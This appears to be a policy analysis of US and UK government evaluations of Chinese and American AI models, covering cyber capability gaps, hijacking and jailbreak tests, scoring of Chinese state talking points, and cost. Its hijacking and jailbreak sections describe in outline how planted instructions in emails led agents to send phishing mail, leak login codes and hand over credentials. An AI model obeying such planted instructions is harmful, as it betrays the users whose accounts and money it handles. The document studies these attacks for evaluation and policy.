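UK AISI later tested American models on a harder network. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a simulation with stronger security and no planted route, which both Astra models solved in every completed run. GPT-5.6 Sol never solved it. GPT-6.2 Astra needed just over five hours, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). The network still had no human defenders, but these results remove one of the main reservations about "The Last Ones", at least for the two Astra models. UK AISI has not published a result for any Chinese model on this network.

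### How much time do defenders have?

UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026, estimated that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro were 4 to 7 months behind the best closed models. For most of 2025, UK AISI's internal estimates of the gap had been 6 to 10 months.

The lower end of the range comes from 70 short tasks that test particular skills, at four levels from technically competent novice to expert. Each model attempted each task five times. At all four levels, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which were released four months earlier. CAISI found the same four-month gap with a different set of tests, so the estimate for GLM-5.2 is better supported than most. V4 Pro did about as well as Opus 4.5, which was released five months earlier.

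On "The Last Ones", one of UK AISI's simulated networks, GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. V4 Pro did worse than Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been at the cyber frontier even when it was new. V4 Pro's lag on long attacks was therefore more than seven months, outside the headline range. UK AISI gives the simulated networks less weight because it has only a few of them and can't tell whether a model that stalls lacks hacking skill or the ability to plan over a long period.

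These estimates compare Chinese models with American ones from February 2026 or earlier. In April, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps in cyber skill that UK AISI had ever recorded, and UK AISI warned that its estimate doesn't predict whether open models will repeat them. Barry's later estimate for Epoch AI, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, found a longer lag, matching GLM-5.3 to the best closed models of six to seven months earlier. UK AISI planned to run its full set of tests on Kimi K3 once the weights were public, but its blog listed no results by late November.

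A shrinking lag gives defenders less time to prepare. This matters more when the model that catches up has open weights, because nobody can undo its release. UK AISI calls the result "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse".

Suppose companies need six months to repair the weaknesses that a new American model can exploit. They finish four months early if an open model matches it after ten months, but a month late if one matches it after five. The developer of a closed model could restrict access for that month, but nobody can restrict access to weights that thousands of people have downloaded. A company that never makes the repairs stays exposed to every copy.

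Moonshot AI has since published Kimi K3's weights under a licence that lets others use, modify and distribute them. The model has 2.8 trillion parameters, which take up 2.8 terabytes at one byte each, so it won't run on an ordinary computer. Most amateurs therefore can't run it themselves, but a criminal group could run it on rented servers.

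## Are Chinese models easier to hijack and misuse?

CAISI found in 2025 that DeepSeek's models were far easier to hijack and misuse than American ones. By mid-2026, whether this was true of Chinese models depended on the model and the kind of attack. CAISI has published full tests of hijacking and misuse only twice, for three DeepSeek models in September 2025 and for GLM-5.2 in July 2026. It has also published a short finding about Kimi K3's safeguards.

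When an attacker hijacks an agent, the victim is the agent's user, who may lose passwords or money. In misuse, the user is the attacker and harms somebody else. The difference matters especially for open-weight models. A company that runs an agent on a downloaded model wants to keep the model's resistance to hijacking and may add protections, while a criminal who downloads the same model wants to remove its refusals.

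### Hijacking

CAISI used AgentDojo for the DeepSeek report, according to Tom's Hardware's *U.S. Commerce Sec. Lutnick says American AI dominates DeepSeek* (2025). AgentDojo is a public test framework in which an agent does routine work with tools such as an email account while the tester tries to hijack it. NIST reported that agents built on R1-0528, DeepSeek's most secure model, were on average 12 times more likely than American frontier models to follow planted instructions. In the simulation, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and handed over login credentials.

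A ratio of 12 could mean 12% against 1% or 48% against 4%, which are very different risks. Press accounts of the full report give some of the underlying rates. *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* (Ticong, 2025) reported that R1 tried to send out two-factor login codes in 37% of tests, compared with 4% for US models. Daily Security Review's *NIST Flags DeepSeek Adoption Over Security, Censorship and Cost Concerns* reported that V3.1 sent phishing emails in 48% of hijacking attempts and the leading US model did so in none.

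Even a 4% success rate is a concern for a company whose agent reads email from strangers. If each attempt were independent, an attacker who sent 25 emails would have a 64% chance of at least one success. At 37%, five emails would give a 90% chance. An attacker would need fewer emails against the weaker model, and the victim would get fewer warnings.

CAISI tested GLM-5.2 with HijackEval, its own private benchmark. The agent works in a simulated office with invented emails, calendar events and documents. CAISI combined four attacker tasks with these three places to hide an attack, and collected 31 attack texts from online sources. For each model and combination, it found the most effective text on a development set of scenarios, then measured that text's success on a separate test set.

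The second set of trials keeps lucky results from inflating the estimate. Suppose all 31 attacks work 10% of the time, and the tester tries each one 20 times. There is about a 75% chance that at least one will succeed in a quarter or more of its trials by luck. Reporting that figure would overstate the danger, whereas new trials would bring the estimate back towards 10%. The procedure also resembles a real attack, because an attacker would reuse whatever worked before.

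None of the public attacks hijacked GLM-5.2, but developers can find those attacks online and train their models to resist them. CAISI had encountered this problem in earlier work on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. An upgraded version resisted the old attacks much better than its predecessor, but new attacks that CAISI wrote for that version succeeded far more often.

For GLM-5.2, CAISI also used an automated system that searches for attacks suited to each model and records the best success rate so far after each new candidate attack. CAISI ran the search five times per model, but with only one attacker task, hidden in one place. GLM-5.2 withstood more candidates than the other open-weight models and fewer than the closed American ones. CAISI concluded that it was "probably" more robust than other open-weight models. The open-weight models in this part of the report were all Chinese, so the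 results don't show whether GLM-5.2 is more robust than an American open-weight model.

Human attackers have tested a wider range of models. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* describes a contest run by the security company Gray Swan, in which more than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts to hijack 13 models. According to *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026), these included the Chinese models DeepSeek, Kimi K2 and Alibaba's Qwen3 VL, alongside models from six American developers. The organisers hid the models' names so that participants wouldn't choose targets by reputation.

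Participants hijacked every model at least once. Attack success rates differed sharply between models, and the more capable models weren't always more robust. Attacks that worked on robust models often worked on less robust ones too, but the reverse was rare. This is another reason for caution about GLM-5.2's perfect score. If most of the 31 public attacks were developed against less robust models, a fairly robust model could resist all of them and still be vulnerable to an attack developed against a more robust one.

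Some independent results point in the opposite direction from CAISI's. *Taxonomy, Evaluation and Exploitation of IPI-Centric LLM Agent Defense Frameworks* (2025) covers three hijacking benchmarks, including AgentDojo, and reports that attacks succeeded less often against DeepSeek-V3 than against OpenAI's GPT-4o. Both models are older than those in CAISI's report, and the attacks were different, so both findings can be true.

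*Beyond Direct Access* (2026) studies "resource hijacking", which exploits the way an agent uses the resources available to it. With the same agent software and tasks, attacks succeeded 89.6% of the time against GPT-5.5, 84.1% against DeepSeek V4 Pro and 82.8% against Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max. American models' lead on CAISI's tests may therefore come from training against familiar kinds of attack, and may not carry over to unfamiliar ones.

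### Openly malicious requests

The 2025 jailbreak results were even more lopsided than the hijacking results. When CAISI used a common jailbreaking technique, R1-0528 responded to 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the US reference models. Ticong reported that DeepSeek gave detailed answers on subjects such as phishing and malware 95–100% of the time, compared with 5–12% for the US models.

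Another team had already found the same weakness. Fortune (2025) reported in February that researchers from Cisco and the University of Pennsylvania had tried 50 jailbreak prompts on R1 and all had worked. That result means the true success rate for prompts of that kind is very likely above 93%. According to SecurityWeek, the team also tested five American models, including Meta's open-weight Llama 3.1 405B, and only R1 failed every time. The team chose its own prompts and had no part in CAISI's work, so the weakness in R1 is well established.

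DeepSeek's other models don't all share R1's weakness to the same degree. In *ForesightSafety Bench* (2026), jailbreaks succeeded 9.6% of the time against DeepSeek-V3.2 and 45.3% of the time against a variant, DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Without a jailbreak, the variant gave harmful answers to 11.7% of requests, compared with 0.3% for the standard version. DeepSeek developed both models, so the difference must come from how it trained each one.

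GLM-5.2 did much better than the DeepSeek models of 2025. CAISI tested it with 30 openly malicious cyber requests, ranging from planning attacks to getting around security software. It refused most of them, both when asked directly and when the requests were combined with whichever of 30 public jailbreaks worked best on it. Each request counts for 3.3 percentage points, so small differences between models on this test mean little.

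CAISI also measured how useful the answers were by counting how many keywords from a list for each question appeared in the response. The best jailbreak tended to reduce the relevant detail in GLM-5.2's answers. A jailbreak can make a model's answers worse even as it gets the model to comply, and a simple compliance rate would still count those answers as successes for the attacker.

GLM-5.2's safeguards were weaker in biology. It answered sensitive questions less often than the other Chinese models CAISI tested, but much more often and in more detail than the American ones. CAISI did not check whether the answers were accurate.

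DeepSeek V4 Pro, released two months before GLM-5.2, shows that testing without jailbreaks can be misleading. In *Security Stress Test*, Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine (2026) asked it for help with weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and terrorism. The model blocked every plain request, but it complied 98–100% of the time under three attacks that took between 15 minutes and two and a half hours of work. One of the attacks had been public since DeepSeek's previous model and still worked unchanged. The answers were nearly as good as the model's normal work in biology, chemistry and coding.

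That old jailbreak also casts doubt on the 9.6% in *ForesightSafety Bench*, because it was written for DeepSeek-V3.2, the model that appears robust there. A low score can mean that a model is hard to jailbreak or that the tester's attacks were poor, and the score alone doesn't show which. CAISI's result for GLM-5.2 has the same limit, since CAISI tested its safeguards using only public jailbreaks, without the automated search for new attacks that it ran for hijacking.

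In July 2026 the cloud company Ubicloud compared four models on public refusal benchmarks. Kimi K2.6 and Nemotron 3 Ultra, an American open-weight model, scored within 1.4 points of Anthropic's Claude, and DeepSeek V4 Pro was the only outlier. Ubicloud warned that developers optimise their models heavily for these benchmarks. Still, Struppek and colleagues also found V4 Pro weak, and Ubicloud's results give no sign that Chinese models as a group are weaker than American open-weight ones.

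### Requests that look like ordinary security work

GLM-5.2's refusals disappeared when CAISI gave it exploit-development work without an openly malicious purpose, and it never refused any of the ten ExploitBench tasks. Similarly, UK AISI and CAISI found that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from developing exploits or attacking a simulated network. UK AISI reported that DeepSeek V4 Pro occasionally refused tasks, mainly in reverse engineering (working out how a finished program functions), but a few repeat attempts got past those refusals.

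A model that refuses only when a request mentions a crime will miss harmful requests that don't mention one. Professional security testers also write exploits, so a developer can't train a model to refuse all exploit writing without blocking legitimate defensive work.

American models' trained refusals don't seem to stop exploit work either. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 scored about 40% on ExploitBench with only those refusals active, which they could not have done if they had refused most of the tasks. If the public versions block exploit work, that is probably mostly because of their filters. So the finding that GLM-5.2 never refused is more about missing filters than careless training.

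### Filters on one side only

In its 2026 security and safeguard tests, CAISI left the American providers' filters on but ran the Chinese models without filters, as someone hosting a downloaded copy would.

This set-up gives a fair comparison for a company choosing between a public American service and a bare copy of GLM-5.2, or for anyone who wants to know which model an attacker would find more convenient. But the results can't show whether Chinese developers train their models less carefully. Suppose an American and a Chinese model have had identical safety training and both answer half of all jailbroken requests. If the American provider's filter catches 90% of the harmful answers, the American service will score 5% and the Chinese model 50%, a gap caused entirely by the filter.

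The filters matter most in biology, where Anthropic has put much of its effort and CAISI found GLM-5.2 clearly more permissive than the American models. They also matter for hijacking if a provider screens what its agents read.

Testers could avoid the problem by comparing open-weight models with each other. CAISI's 2025 tests included one American open-weight model, OpenAI's gpt-oss. NIST's summary gives only a combined figure for the US models, which complied with 8% of requests under the jailbreak. If all four US models received the same requests, gpt-oss complied with at most 32% of them, and that would require the other three to have refused everything. If Ticong's range of 5–12% covers each US model separately, gpt-oss complied with at most 12%. Both limits are far below DeepSeek's 94%, so the American providers' filters can't explain the whole gap.

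The hijacking result is less well supported. NIST compared R1-0528 with "U.S. frontier models", which may not include gpt-oss, so the factor of 12 may come entirely from comparing an open-weight Chinese model with closed American ones. Ticong wrote that CAISI ran every model on its own machines, which would have removed the filters from both sides, but CAISI can't have done this with GPT-5 and Opus 4, because their developers keep the weights private.

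In CAISI's 2026 report, the American models in the security and safeguard tests were Opus 4.6, 4.7 and 4.8 and GPT-5.5, none of which is open-weight. CAISI could have separated the effects of training from those of filtering by adding gpt-oss, or by repeating the tests on the unfiltered versions of Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 that it already had for the capability tests.

The best-known complaint about fairness came from Hartford in *The Demonization of DeepSeek*. He makes models that don't refuse requests, so he has a stake in the argument. He called the 2025 report a "political hit piece" and objected that NIST had not compared DeepSeek with other open models. He overlooked gpt-oss, which the report did include, but a single American model is a weak basis for comparison, so he was partly right. He also attributed DeepSeek's weakness to lower spending on safety training. That may well be true,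 but a company that builds an agent on R1 bears the same risk whatever the reason.

Hartford's better point is that the report contains no evidence of backdoors or spying. An agent that obeys a stranger's email is badly protected, but nothing in the hijacking results suggests that DeepSeek intended this. Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025) quoted a broader conclusion from Congress, that "PRC models are easier to subvert". CAISI had tested three models from one developer, and GLM-5.2's results ten months later count against applying the claim to every Chinese model.

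### What a refusal is worth once the weights are public

Anyone who has the weights of a model, American or Chinese, can remove its safeguards. A refusal score for an open-weight model therefore measures how hard it is for an ordinary user to misuse an unmodified copy, and perhaps how much care its developer took, but not how much help a determined attacker could get.

In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks* (2025), OpenAI compared its gpt-oss model before and after training it to be as capable as possible in biology. The released version scored zero on one set of long written questions because it refused to answer, so the score did not measure what it knew. OpenAI judged the gpt-oss models generally very capable at questions of this type, though far short of human experts at tasks such as finding faults in laboratory procedures.

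Refusals are a stronger safeguard in a closed model because users can't alter the weights and the provider can improve the protections later, as OpenAI did with ChatGPT Agent. DeepSeek can fix the old jailbreak in its next model and add a filter to its own service, but Struppek and colleagues point out that nobody can patch the copies people have already downloaded.

Open weights also let other people make a model safer. Ticong reported that Huawei had worked with Zhejiang University on a version of R1 called DeepSeek-R1-Safe, which Huawei says blocks nearly all common threats. If the claim is right, a company worried about hijacking or harmful requests from customers could choose that version, though criminals could still download the original.

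## How does CAISI measure whether a model repeats Chinese state positions?

CAISI asks a model politically sensitive questions about China and measures how many Chinese Communist Party (CCP) talking points it repeats. Unlike the tests for hijacking and jailbreaks, this one needs no attacker, because an ordinary user might ask the same questions. CAISI has published scores in only two reports, on DeepSeek's models in September 2025 and on Kimi K2 Thinking that December. Chinese models with published scores in both languages scored low in English and considerably higher in Chinese.

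### From an answer to a score

The first version of the test had 190 questions about Chinese history, politics and foreign relations, according to Daily Security Review. iHLS, a security news site, gives the same number. The model answers in its own words. CAISI's dataset also contains "narrative flags", the party positions that an answer might repeat. CAISI defines its "CCP alignment score" as the average percentage of talking points that a model aligns with when answering a question from the dataset:

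score = average over all questions of (talking points repeated ÷ talking points listed)

Take an invented question, "Why did people in Hong Kong protest in 2019?", and suppose the dataset lists four talking points for it:

- foreign governments organised the protests
- most of the protesters were criminals
- the police showed restraint throughout
- the security law of 2020 restored order with broad public support

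A model answers that residents objected to a bill allowing extradition to mainland China, that Beijing blamed foreign governments, and that the security law brought back a stability most residents welcomed. The answer endorses the last talking point. It attributes the blame on foreign governments to Beijing, which a careful scorer would presumably not count as an endorsement, so it scores 1 out of 4, or 25%. If the model endorses nothing on three other questions, its average over the four is about 6%.

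It is less clear who wrote the real list. NIST says that CAISI built its private benchmarks with academic institutions and other federal agencies, but its summary doesn't name the partners for this benchmark. The State Department is a plausible candidate. A July 2025 Reuters story in The Standard, *US scrutinizes Chinese AI for ideological bias memo shows*, describes a joint project in which State and Commerce Department officials gave models such as R1 and Alibaba's Qwen 3 standard lists of questions in Chinese and English and scored the answers. CAISI is part of the Commerce Department and its test has a similar design, but the story doesn't mention CAISI, and NIST's summary doesn't mention the project.

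### What the two reports found

NIST reported that DeepSeek's models echoed four times as many "inaccurate and misleading" Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models. Ticong gave some of the underlying scores, with V3.1 at 5% in English and 12% in Chinese, and the American models at 2–3%. V3.1's score was therefore at least four times as high as the American models' in Chinese, but only about twice as high in English.

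The English gap might be noise. With 190 questions, the standard error could be as large as 1.6 points for a score of 5% and 1.2 points for a score of 3%. The 2-point gap could then be only one standard error of the difference, while the 9-point Chinese gap would be more than three.

Kimi K2 Thinking scored about 26% in Chinese and 7% in English, and CAISI found minimal censorship in Spanish and Arabic. CAISI called the model "highly censored" in Chinese, at a level similar to R1-0528, the most censored Chinese model it had tested.

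CAISI expanded both the questions and the narrative flags between the two reports, and it warns that the scores aren't directly comparable. Kimi K2 Thinking's 26% and DeepSeek V3.1's 12% therefore don't show that Moonshot AI's model follows the party line twice as closely. For example, if CAISI added two talking points to the Hong Kong question and the answer matched one of them, the same answer would go from 1 out of 4, or 25%, to 2 out of 6, or 33%. New questions on more sensitive subjects would also raise the average. Kimi K2 Thinking and R1-0528 can be compared because CAISI ran both on the expanded dataset.

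One plausible reason for the language gap is that much of the Chinese text available for training comes from a censored internet, while Spanish and Arabic text does not. But not every test finds such a gap. *Controlling information in the age of AI* describes a test of three Chinese chatbots with over 100 prompts on about 30 topics. The chatbots either refused to answer or followed Beijing's official account, and their answers in English, French and Japanese were almost identical to those in Mandarin. Filters may account for some of the difference between these results and CAISI's, because a company that runs a chatbot can filter its answers in every language, whereas CAISI ran DeepSeek's models from downloaded weights.

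Who runs the model also seems to matter. *Auditing Proprietary Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) found that R1 gave unusual answers on China but the version hosted by Amazon's cloud service did not. Yet a study of R1 run on local machines, described by CEIAS, a Central European institute for Asian studies, found censorship in the model itself. An American company would have to test its own copy to know how it behaves.

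### Who decides what is misleading?

The DeepSeek summary counted "inaccurate and misleading" narratives, while the Kimi K2 Thinking report refers only to "talking points", which can be accurate. Testers can check a denial that China held Uyghurs in camps against the evidence. But party officials also often repeat that China has lifted hundreds of millions of people out of poverty, which is broadly true. If the list includes points like that, an accurate answer raises a model's score, which might be one reason American models don't score zero.

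Territorial claims are even harder to assess. The memo that Reuters saw treated support for China's claims in the South China Sea as alignment with Beijing. Several governments dispute those islands, so a model that backs China is at fault for taking a side rather than for stating a falsehood.

The American government also has an interest in the result. A State Department official told Reuters that the department might publish its evaluations to raise the alarm about ideologically slanted Chinese tools. That interest gives a sceptic reason to ask for a judge outside the government, though it doesn't make the scores wrong.

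A test can rely less on official judgement by using only false claims. NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sources, tested Chinese models on ten claims it had identified as false. This avoids penalising true statements, though NewsGuard still chooses the claims. It tested Western models on only two of the ten, so its comparison between countries is weak.

*Auditing Proprietary Alignment in Large Language Models* measures how far a model's answers deviate from those of a group of baseline models, not from a standard of truth. On 100 questions about subjects sensitive in China, R1 deviated more than the baselines in all ten categories. On 100 politically sensitive questions about the United States, it did not deviate significantly. This control suggests that R1's training affected its treatment of China in particular and not politics in general. CAISI's published summaries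 give no such control. The paper's weakness is that most of its baselines were Western, and it warns that Eastern models might have given a different result. CAISI's finding of "four times as many" has a similar weakness, since the American models are its reference point.

Some researchers use one AI model to grade another's answers. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) put 30 neutrally worded questions, on subjects such as Tiananmen Square and Tibet, to DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 and had Anthropic's Claude rate the answers for agreement with Chinese government positions and for censorship. This method is cheap and consistent, but its measure of how closely a Chinese model follows Beijing depends on an American company's model.

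### Refusals and omissions

A model that refuses to discuss Tiananmen Square repeats no talking points under CAISI's definition. Unless CAISI treats refusals separately, that model scores zero, the same as one that gives a full and accurate account, and a developer could lower its model's score by training it to refuse. CAISI nevertheless labels its chart "censorship" and says that a higher score means more censorship.

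The State and Commerce officials avoided this problem by recording first whether the model engaged with the question, then how closely its answer matched Beijing's line. Noels, Bied and colleagues (2025) made a similar distinction in *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About*. They asked 14 models from Western countries, China and Russia about political figures, using the six official languages of the United Nations. They counted refusals and error messages as "hard" censorship, and omitting or playing down important facts as "soft" censorship. Models typically showed one kind, rarely both, so a test that detects only one can rank models in the wrong order.

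The SpeechMap project tested R1-0528 and other Chinese models on 50 China-sensitive questions in English, Chinese and Finnish, with Finnish as a control. According to China Media Project (2025), a research group that studies Chinese media, SpeechMap separates complete answers from evasive ones, in which the model responds without really answering. A polite evasion or an answer that leaves out the main fact might contain no talking points at all. CEIAS lists such omissions as a fault, along with disputing the question's premise and inventing facts.

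The most serious gap may concern what models refuse to do rather than what they say. *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (2026) tested ten models with requests that were identical except that they were set in China, a foreign country or a fictional one. Chinese models were substantially more likely to refuse when the setting was China. Refusals depended more on whether a request might bring people together than on its politics, and models refused more often when asked to help mobilise people, even for peaceful activities in support of the government. In Chinese, deflection partly replaced outright refusal. A count of talking points would miss this pattern, because a model can refuse to help organise a rally without saying anything about the party.

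How the tester words a question also affects the result. In March 2025 a writer for the Internet Governance Project (2025), a research group at Georgia Tech, got R1 to call Xi Jinping a dictator and to say that China ran concentration camps in Xinjiang, without any advanced jailbreak. This is consistent with CAISI's own scores, which imply that models don't repeat most talking points, but it counts against describing R1 as a propaganda machine. The ease of getting such answers also fits the finding in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* that the strictest models aren't the hardest to circumvent.

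### Influence from other governments

CAISI's score covers only the Chinese Communist Party's positions, as its mandate for testing Chinese models suggests. A Chinese model can also repeat another government's positions. CEPA, a think tank that works on European security, described an audit of six models on seven questions about the war in Ukraine. DeepSeek's answers in English and Ukrainian were largely accurate, but several in Russian endorsed Kremlin talking points. A dataset about Chinese positions would not detect those answers unless Beijing had adopted the same points.

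American models have a similar problem. Fortune (2026) reported on a study by the Oversight Board, which Meta set up to review its content decisions. Researchers in Australia asked ten commercial models, most of them American, for political criticism of ten countries. The models refused 34% of requests about five countries with restrictive speech laws, including China, Saudi Arabia and Thailand, and 14% of requests about five freer ones. The board calls this "censorship-by-proxy" because the restrictions affect users outside the countries that impose them.

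Influence can also come through the sources a model cites. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD, 2026), a hawkish Washington think tank, found that 52% of answers by ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini about current conflicts cited state-aligned propaganda sources. It blamed news organisations that block AI companies' software, which leaves the models more reliant on state media. A citation isn't an endorsement, so this figure isn't comparable with CAISI's scores. But if the concern is foreign influence on Americans, the models most Americans use deserve the same scrutiny.

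### Is a score of 7% a national-security matter?

NIST says that censorship, together with DeepSeek's security weaknesses, may pose a risk to developers, consumers and national security. The published scores only weakly support this for English speakers. Kimi K2 Thinking aligned with about 7% of the talking points, even though the questions were deliberately sensitive. Most users rarely ask a model about topics such as Xinjiang, so they would normally encounter these talking points much less often.

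Even an average of 7% may be a concern. It could reflect a slight tilt in many answers or complete repetition of the party line in a few, perhaps on every question about Taiwan. Complete repetition would matter far more in a crisis. The effect may also extend beyond sensitive subjects, since CEIAS cites a study that found party slogans in R1's answers about culture and tourism. The Chinese-language scores are a stronger reason for concern, especially for readers in Taiwan and Chinese communities abroad, who may use these models but don't live under Beijing's censorship.

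FDD (2025) described a finding that is closer to what "security" usually means. The cybersecurity company CrowdStrike found that DeepSeek's models tended to write flawed code when the prompt contained references that Beijing considers sensitive, particularly to repressed minorities. A Tibetan organisation could therefore get less secure software without asking the model anything political. The flaws need not be deliberate, because training a model to avoid certain subjects might also make it worse at other tasks when a prompt mentions them. CAISI's alignment score can't detect this effect because flawed code contains no talking points.

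Open weights make the censorship easier to undo. *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows* (Albergotti, 2026) reported that one of DeepSeek's models answered that there was no evidence of Uyghur detention camps, while a model distilled from it answered that the Chinese state had held Uyghurs in "internment-type facilities". A score for the original model may therefore be a poor guide to the products that other companies build from it.

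### No scores since December 2025

CAISI's reports on DeepSeek V4 Pro, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 don't score the models' alignment with party narratives, although the Action Plan specifically called for this research. CAISI does not seem to have publicly explained why, though the plan's phrase "as appropriate" gives it some discretion over what to publish. The Kimi K3 report covers only cyber, so such a test would have been out of place there, but that doesn't explain the other two reports.

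*InfoOps Bench* (2026) gives some idea of what CAISI might have found. It compares how often models comply with requests involving benign political claims and requests involving claims critical of China, like those in mainstream Western reporting. DeepSeek V4 Flash complied with 96% of the benign requests and 18% of the critical ones, a drop of 78 percentage points. The drop was 55 points for V4 Pro and 64 for Kimi K3, while ten of the nineteen models tested dropped by less than 10. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 complied more often with the critical requests than with the benign ones.

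These figures measure both refusals and the effect of any filters the provider runs, so they cannot be converted into CAISI's score. They do show that new Chinese models still had strong political restrictions after CAISI stopped publishing results on them.

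## Do Chinese models cost less, and how widely are they used?

CAISI has published two cost comparisons, with opposite results. In September 2025 it found that an American model did the same work as DeepSeek's best model for 35% less. In May 2026 it found that DeepSeek V4 Pro was cheaper than its closest American equivalent on five of seven benchmarks. Both results depend on prices at the time and on who runs the model. Adoption is harder to measure. Developers download Chinese open-weight models more than American ones, but most people who use a chatbot use an American one.

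### How CAISI compares costs

Developers charge for access to their models by the token, usually with separate prices for new input, cached input and output. Cached input is text the provider has already processed, such as the earlier part of a conversation, and can reuse at lower cost. Output is the text the model writes. The cost of a task is the number of tokens of each kind multiplied by its price, then added together.

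A model with a low price per token can still be expensive to run, because it may use many more tokens than another model on the same task. CAISI therefore compares total costs. It chooses one US reference model of similar ability and price, runs it and the Chinese model on the same benchmarks, and averages each model's cost on the tasks that both solved.

Axios reported that the reference model in 2025 was OpenAI's GPT-5 mini. It cost 35% less on average than DeepSeek V3.1 across 13 performance benchmarks. V3.1 therefore cost 54% more than GPT-5 mini (1/0.65), though MeriTalk reported it as 35% more. NIST announced that "DeepSeek models cost more to use than comparable U.S. models", but the 35% figure compares only one DeepSeek model with one American model.

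To compare V4 Pro's cost with that of US models, CAISI excluded every US model that did significantly worse on public benchmarks or cost significantly more per token. Only GPT-5.4 mini remained, with an overall capability score slightly below V4 Pro's. V4 Pro ranged from 53% cheaper to 41% more expensive than GPT-5.4 mini, depending on the benchmark. CAISI left out PortBench because CAISI's cost method can't yet handle partial scores, and ARC-AGI-2 because of technical problems with the GPT-5.4 mini run.

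### The bill for one task

V4 Pro's new input cost more than twice as much as GPT-5.4 mini's at the prices CAISI used, but its cached input cost only a fifth as much. Suppose each model reads 100,000 new tokens, writes 20,000 and rereads 1 million cached tokens:

- V4 Pro: 17.4 + 7.0 + 1.5 = about 26 cents
- GPT-5.4 mini: 7.5 + 9.0 + 7.5 = 24 cents

With 5 million cached tokens instead, V4 Pro costs about 32 cents and GPT-5.4 mini costs 54 cents. The two cost the same at about 1.3 million cached tokens.

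Agents often go well past that point because they reread the whole conversation at every turn. Franzen (2026), in *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash debuts with $0.003/1M off-peak cached-input rate*, says the same of a newer DeepSeek model, whose cached input costs a fiftieth as much as new input. PortBench is a long agent task, so leaving it out probably made V4 Pro look less cheap.

Caching has little effect on the cost of a short exam question, because output makes up most of the bill. V4 Pro's output price was 23% lower than GPT-5.4 mini's, so V4 Pro would cost more only if it wrote at least 29% more tokens.

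### Prices that change within weeks

On 27 April, four days before CAISI published its report, DeepSeek cut its cached-input prices to a tenth of their previous level and offered a temporary 75% discount on V4 Pro, according to The Next Web's *DeepSeek cuts V4-Pro prices by 75% and slashes API cache costs* (2026). CAISI used the new cached price but not the discount, which was reasonable because the offer was due to end on 5 May.

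DeepSeek then extended the discount and, on 22 May, made it permanent, as Zhang reported in *China's DeepSeek to Make 75% Discount on Flagship V4-Pro AI Model Permanent*. At the end of May, all three of DeepSeek's list prices for V4 Pro were exactly a quarter of those CAISI had used. If OpenAI's prices stayed the same, rescaling CAISI's results makes V4 Pro cheaper on all seven benchmarks. It goes from 41% more expensive to 65% cheaper on one benchmark, and from 53% cheaper to 88% cheaper on another.

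Prices then rose. DeepSeek (2026) introduced separate peak and off-peak rates on 16 August, along with an updated V4 Pro. In September, DeepSeek's *Models & Pricing* listed cached input for V4 Pro at $0.022 per million tokens off-peak and $0.044 at peak, six and twelve times the May price. Cost comparisons can go out of date within a month, unlike capability scores for downloaded weights, which stay valid for as long as anyone uses those weights.

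### Who runs the model

CAISI ran V4 Pro on rented cloud servers but calculated its cost from DeepSeek's prices, so the figure is what a DeepSeek customer would have paid.

Some customers don't want to buy from DeepSeek directly. The House Select Committee on the CCP concluded that DeepSeek sends Americans' data to China through infrastructure connected to a company that the US government has designated a Chinese military company. Customers worried about this can use the same open weights through another host, but each host sets its own prices. Doubleword's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813*, for example, lists prices for the August version. The table applies four sets of prices to the two tasks above.

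| Model and prices | New input, per million tokens | Cached input | Output | Task with 1 million cached tokens | Task with 5 million |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.4 mini, as used by CAISI | $0.75 | $0.075 | $4.50 | 24 cents | 54 cents |
| V4 Pro, as used by CAISI | $1.74 | $0.0145 | $3.48 | 26 cents | 32 cents |
| V4 Pro from DeepSeek, end of May | $0.435 | $0.003625 | $0.87 | 6 cents | 8 cents |
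| V4 Pro (August version) from Doubleword, real-time | $1.32 | $0.13 | $3.96 | 34 cents | 86 cents |

V4 Pro costs more than GPT-5.4 mini on both tasks when Doubleword hosts it. Other hosts may charge less, but much of V4 Pro's cost advantage came from DeepSeek's own cached price, which doesn't come with the weights.

A company that runs the model itself pays for servers by the hour, however much it uses them. If a server costs $30 an hour and can generate 10 million tokens an hour, output costs $3 per million tokens at full capacity and $30 at a tenth of capacity. The company also has to supply any filters it wants, whereas American providers include theirs in the price. In return, it keeps its data and isn't affected by a provider's price changes.

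### What the method leaves out

CAISI's filter removes any American model that costs much more per token than V4 Pro, so its comparison can't show that V4 Pro is many times cheaper than an American model. Other comparisons do show large price gaps between Chinese and American models. According to The Decoder, an employee of OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers can use many companies' models, said that Chinese open models are 60–90% cheaper. AsiaOne's *DeepSeek's new AI model is by far the cheapest of well-known models* (2026) cited a research firm's figures for the average cost of running a benchmark test: 3 cents for DeepSeek's smaller V4-Flash, 86 cents for Kimi K3, $1.86 for GPT-5.6 Sol and $3.15 for Claude Fable 5.

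These comparisons ignore differences in ability, which CAISI was right to control for, but they describe a choice that companies make. The Decoder also reported that the startup Lindy moved all its traffic from Anthropic's Claude to DeepSeek, and that its chief executive said the switch saves millions. CAISI's method can't help a company like Lindy decide whether a weaker but much cheaper model is good enough, because it excludes the more expensive American models at the start.

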